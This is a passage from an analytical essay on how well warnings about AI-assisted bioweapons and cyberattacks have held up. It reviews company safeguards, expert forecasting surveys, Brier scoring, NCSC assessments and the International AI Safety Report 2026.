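Companies added safeguards after 2023. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists formal risk thresholds at Google DeepMind, real-time checks of conversations at Anthropic, and stricter rules for OpenAI's models. It also notes Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests about biological weapons. Warnings and safeguards sometimes came close together. In June 2025, OpenAI said that its future models would carry a higher risk of helping people develop biological weapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*).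 The next month, it released ChatGPT agent with extra precautions.

It is much harder to show that the public warnings of 2023 caused these changes. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had already introduced its first protections after its own research revealed the risk. The company might well have done the same even if he had never testified.

The argument that a warning prevented what it predicted can be used to defend the warning whatever happens, because its defenders can say it was right if an attack occurs and that it worked if none does. To avoid this, researchers have to look at cases without safeguards. Amodei's written forecast can be tested this way because it was about models without guardrails. The Active Site trial came close to being such a case, so safeguards probably don't explain why the hands-on part of his forecast had not come true in mid-2025. Safeguards may partly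 explain why there have been no attacks, but he did not forecast one.

### What expert forecasters expected

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, suggests how much safeguards might matter. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities.

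| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these medians, the safeguards and screening would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk:

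(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%

But the experts were considering a scenario in which companies had to keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks. In reality, open models trail the best commercial ones by only a few months, so 0.4% is probably too optimistic.

Oddly, the median expert in the table gave a higher risk for an AI that does well on a test (1.5%) than for one that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus (1.25%), though the second would be far more dangerous. Gaps this small between the medians are probably noise, and neither figure is a precise estimate.

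Most of the experts surveyed did not expect AI to match a top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, only months after the survey. Amodei's July 2023 forecast about this kind of knowledge was much better than theirs, although he made it earlier.

In the institute's later survey, by Parry and colleagues, most forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting novices with AI to do much better in the Active Site trial than they actually did. The two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how much knowledge models would soon provide and overestimated how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory. Amodei's forecast likewise came true sooner for knowledge than for practical work.

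The surveys are also hard to reconcile. By the time of the second one, o3 had matched the virologists, which according to the first panel should have raised the annual risk to 1.5%. Yet the second panel's median for 2028 was 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The panels had different members, which may explain some of the gap. Forecasters may also find a capability more alarming in a hypothetical question than a few months after it has arrived.

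The forecasters in the second survey disagreed widely about the risk, which their median estimate of 0.3% doesn't show. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. An official who told ministers only that experts estimated a 0.3% risk would be leaving out this disagreement, which is the most important thing about the estimate.

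The Brier score won't settle the disagreement soon. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% will score 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% will score 0.000225, a negligible difference. The institute more usefully asked about test scores and trial results as well, which become known within months or a few years and show who is thinking clearly about the problem. Officials could have done the same in 2023 by naming the results they expected to see before the danger they feared became real.

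The warnings could also have drawn on a wider range of people. Of the 15 respondents who predicted the Active Site results best, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. But the groups' median forecasts did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so this is only a weak reason to prefer generalists.

### Whether later assessments improved

In January 2024, in the first major UK assessment after the summit, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It also said that AI lowered the barrier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists (Jacques, 2024, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI, NCSC warns*).

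This warning was more precise than most of those from 2023, because its main forecast had a probability of 95–100% and a period that ended in January 2026. But the forecast can't be scored without knowing how many attacks took place and how many would have taken place without AI. Nobody publishes the second figure, so the high probability is not very informative.

In May 2025 the NCSC published a new assessment covering the period to 2027. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the agency thought attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to support existing methods, and that this would "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of attacks. The stated probability of an increase had therefore fallen from 95–100% in the 2024 assessment to 80–90%. The agency may have become less confident, or it may have been making a different forecast,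 of a further increase from a higher starting point. It described the new assessment as building on the 2024 one, but to interpret the change, readers need to know how accurate the agency thought its earlier forecast had been.

Another judgement from 2025 is a better model. According to Startups Magazine, the agency saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 unless cyber resilience improved significantly. This forecast has a probability of 40–50%, a deadline and a condition. If organisations heed the warning and strengthen their defences, the condition means the forecast no longer applies, so it isn't counted as wrong for preventing what it predicted. It still needs a measure of how vulnerable the systems are and a definition of "significant" improvement.

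The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviewed research and made few forecasts. According to Security Management, it separated harms already happening from risks that had not yet materialised, and told readers how good the evidence was. It found "particularly strong evidence" that AI helps people find software flaws. On biology, it said that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers", but that research was limited and much of the relevant data was classified.

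That distinction between good and weak evidence would have helped readers in 2023. But statements about what AI "can" do are no easier to score now than in 2023, and company leaders have not become more precise. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* cites a warning from Altman that an adversary could use superintelligence to "design a bioweapon". This warning, again, has no date or probability.

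The UK government had the best opportunity to review its own record. When it updated the web version of its 2023 paper in April 2025, it could have added a column showing how each forecast had turned out. Most of the results would have been favourable to the government, and readers could have better judged its next forecasts.
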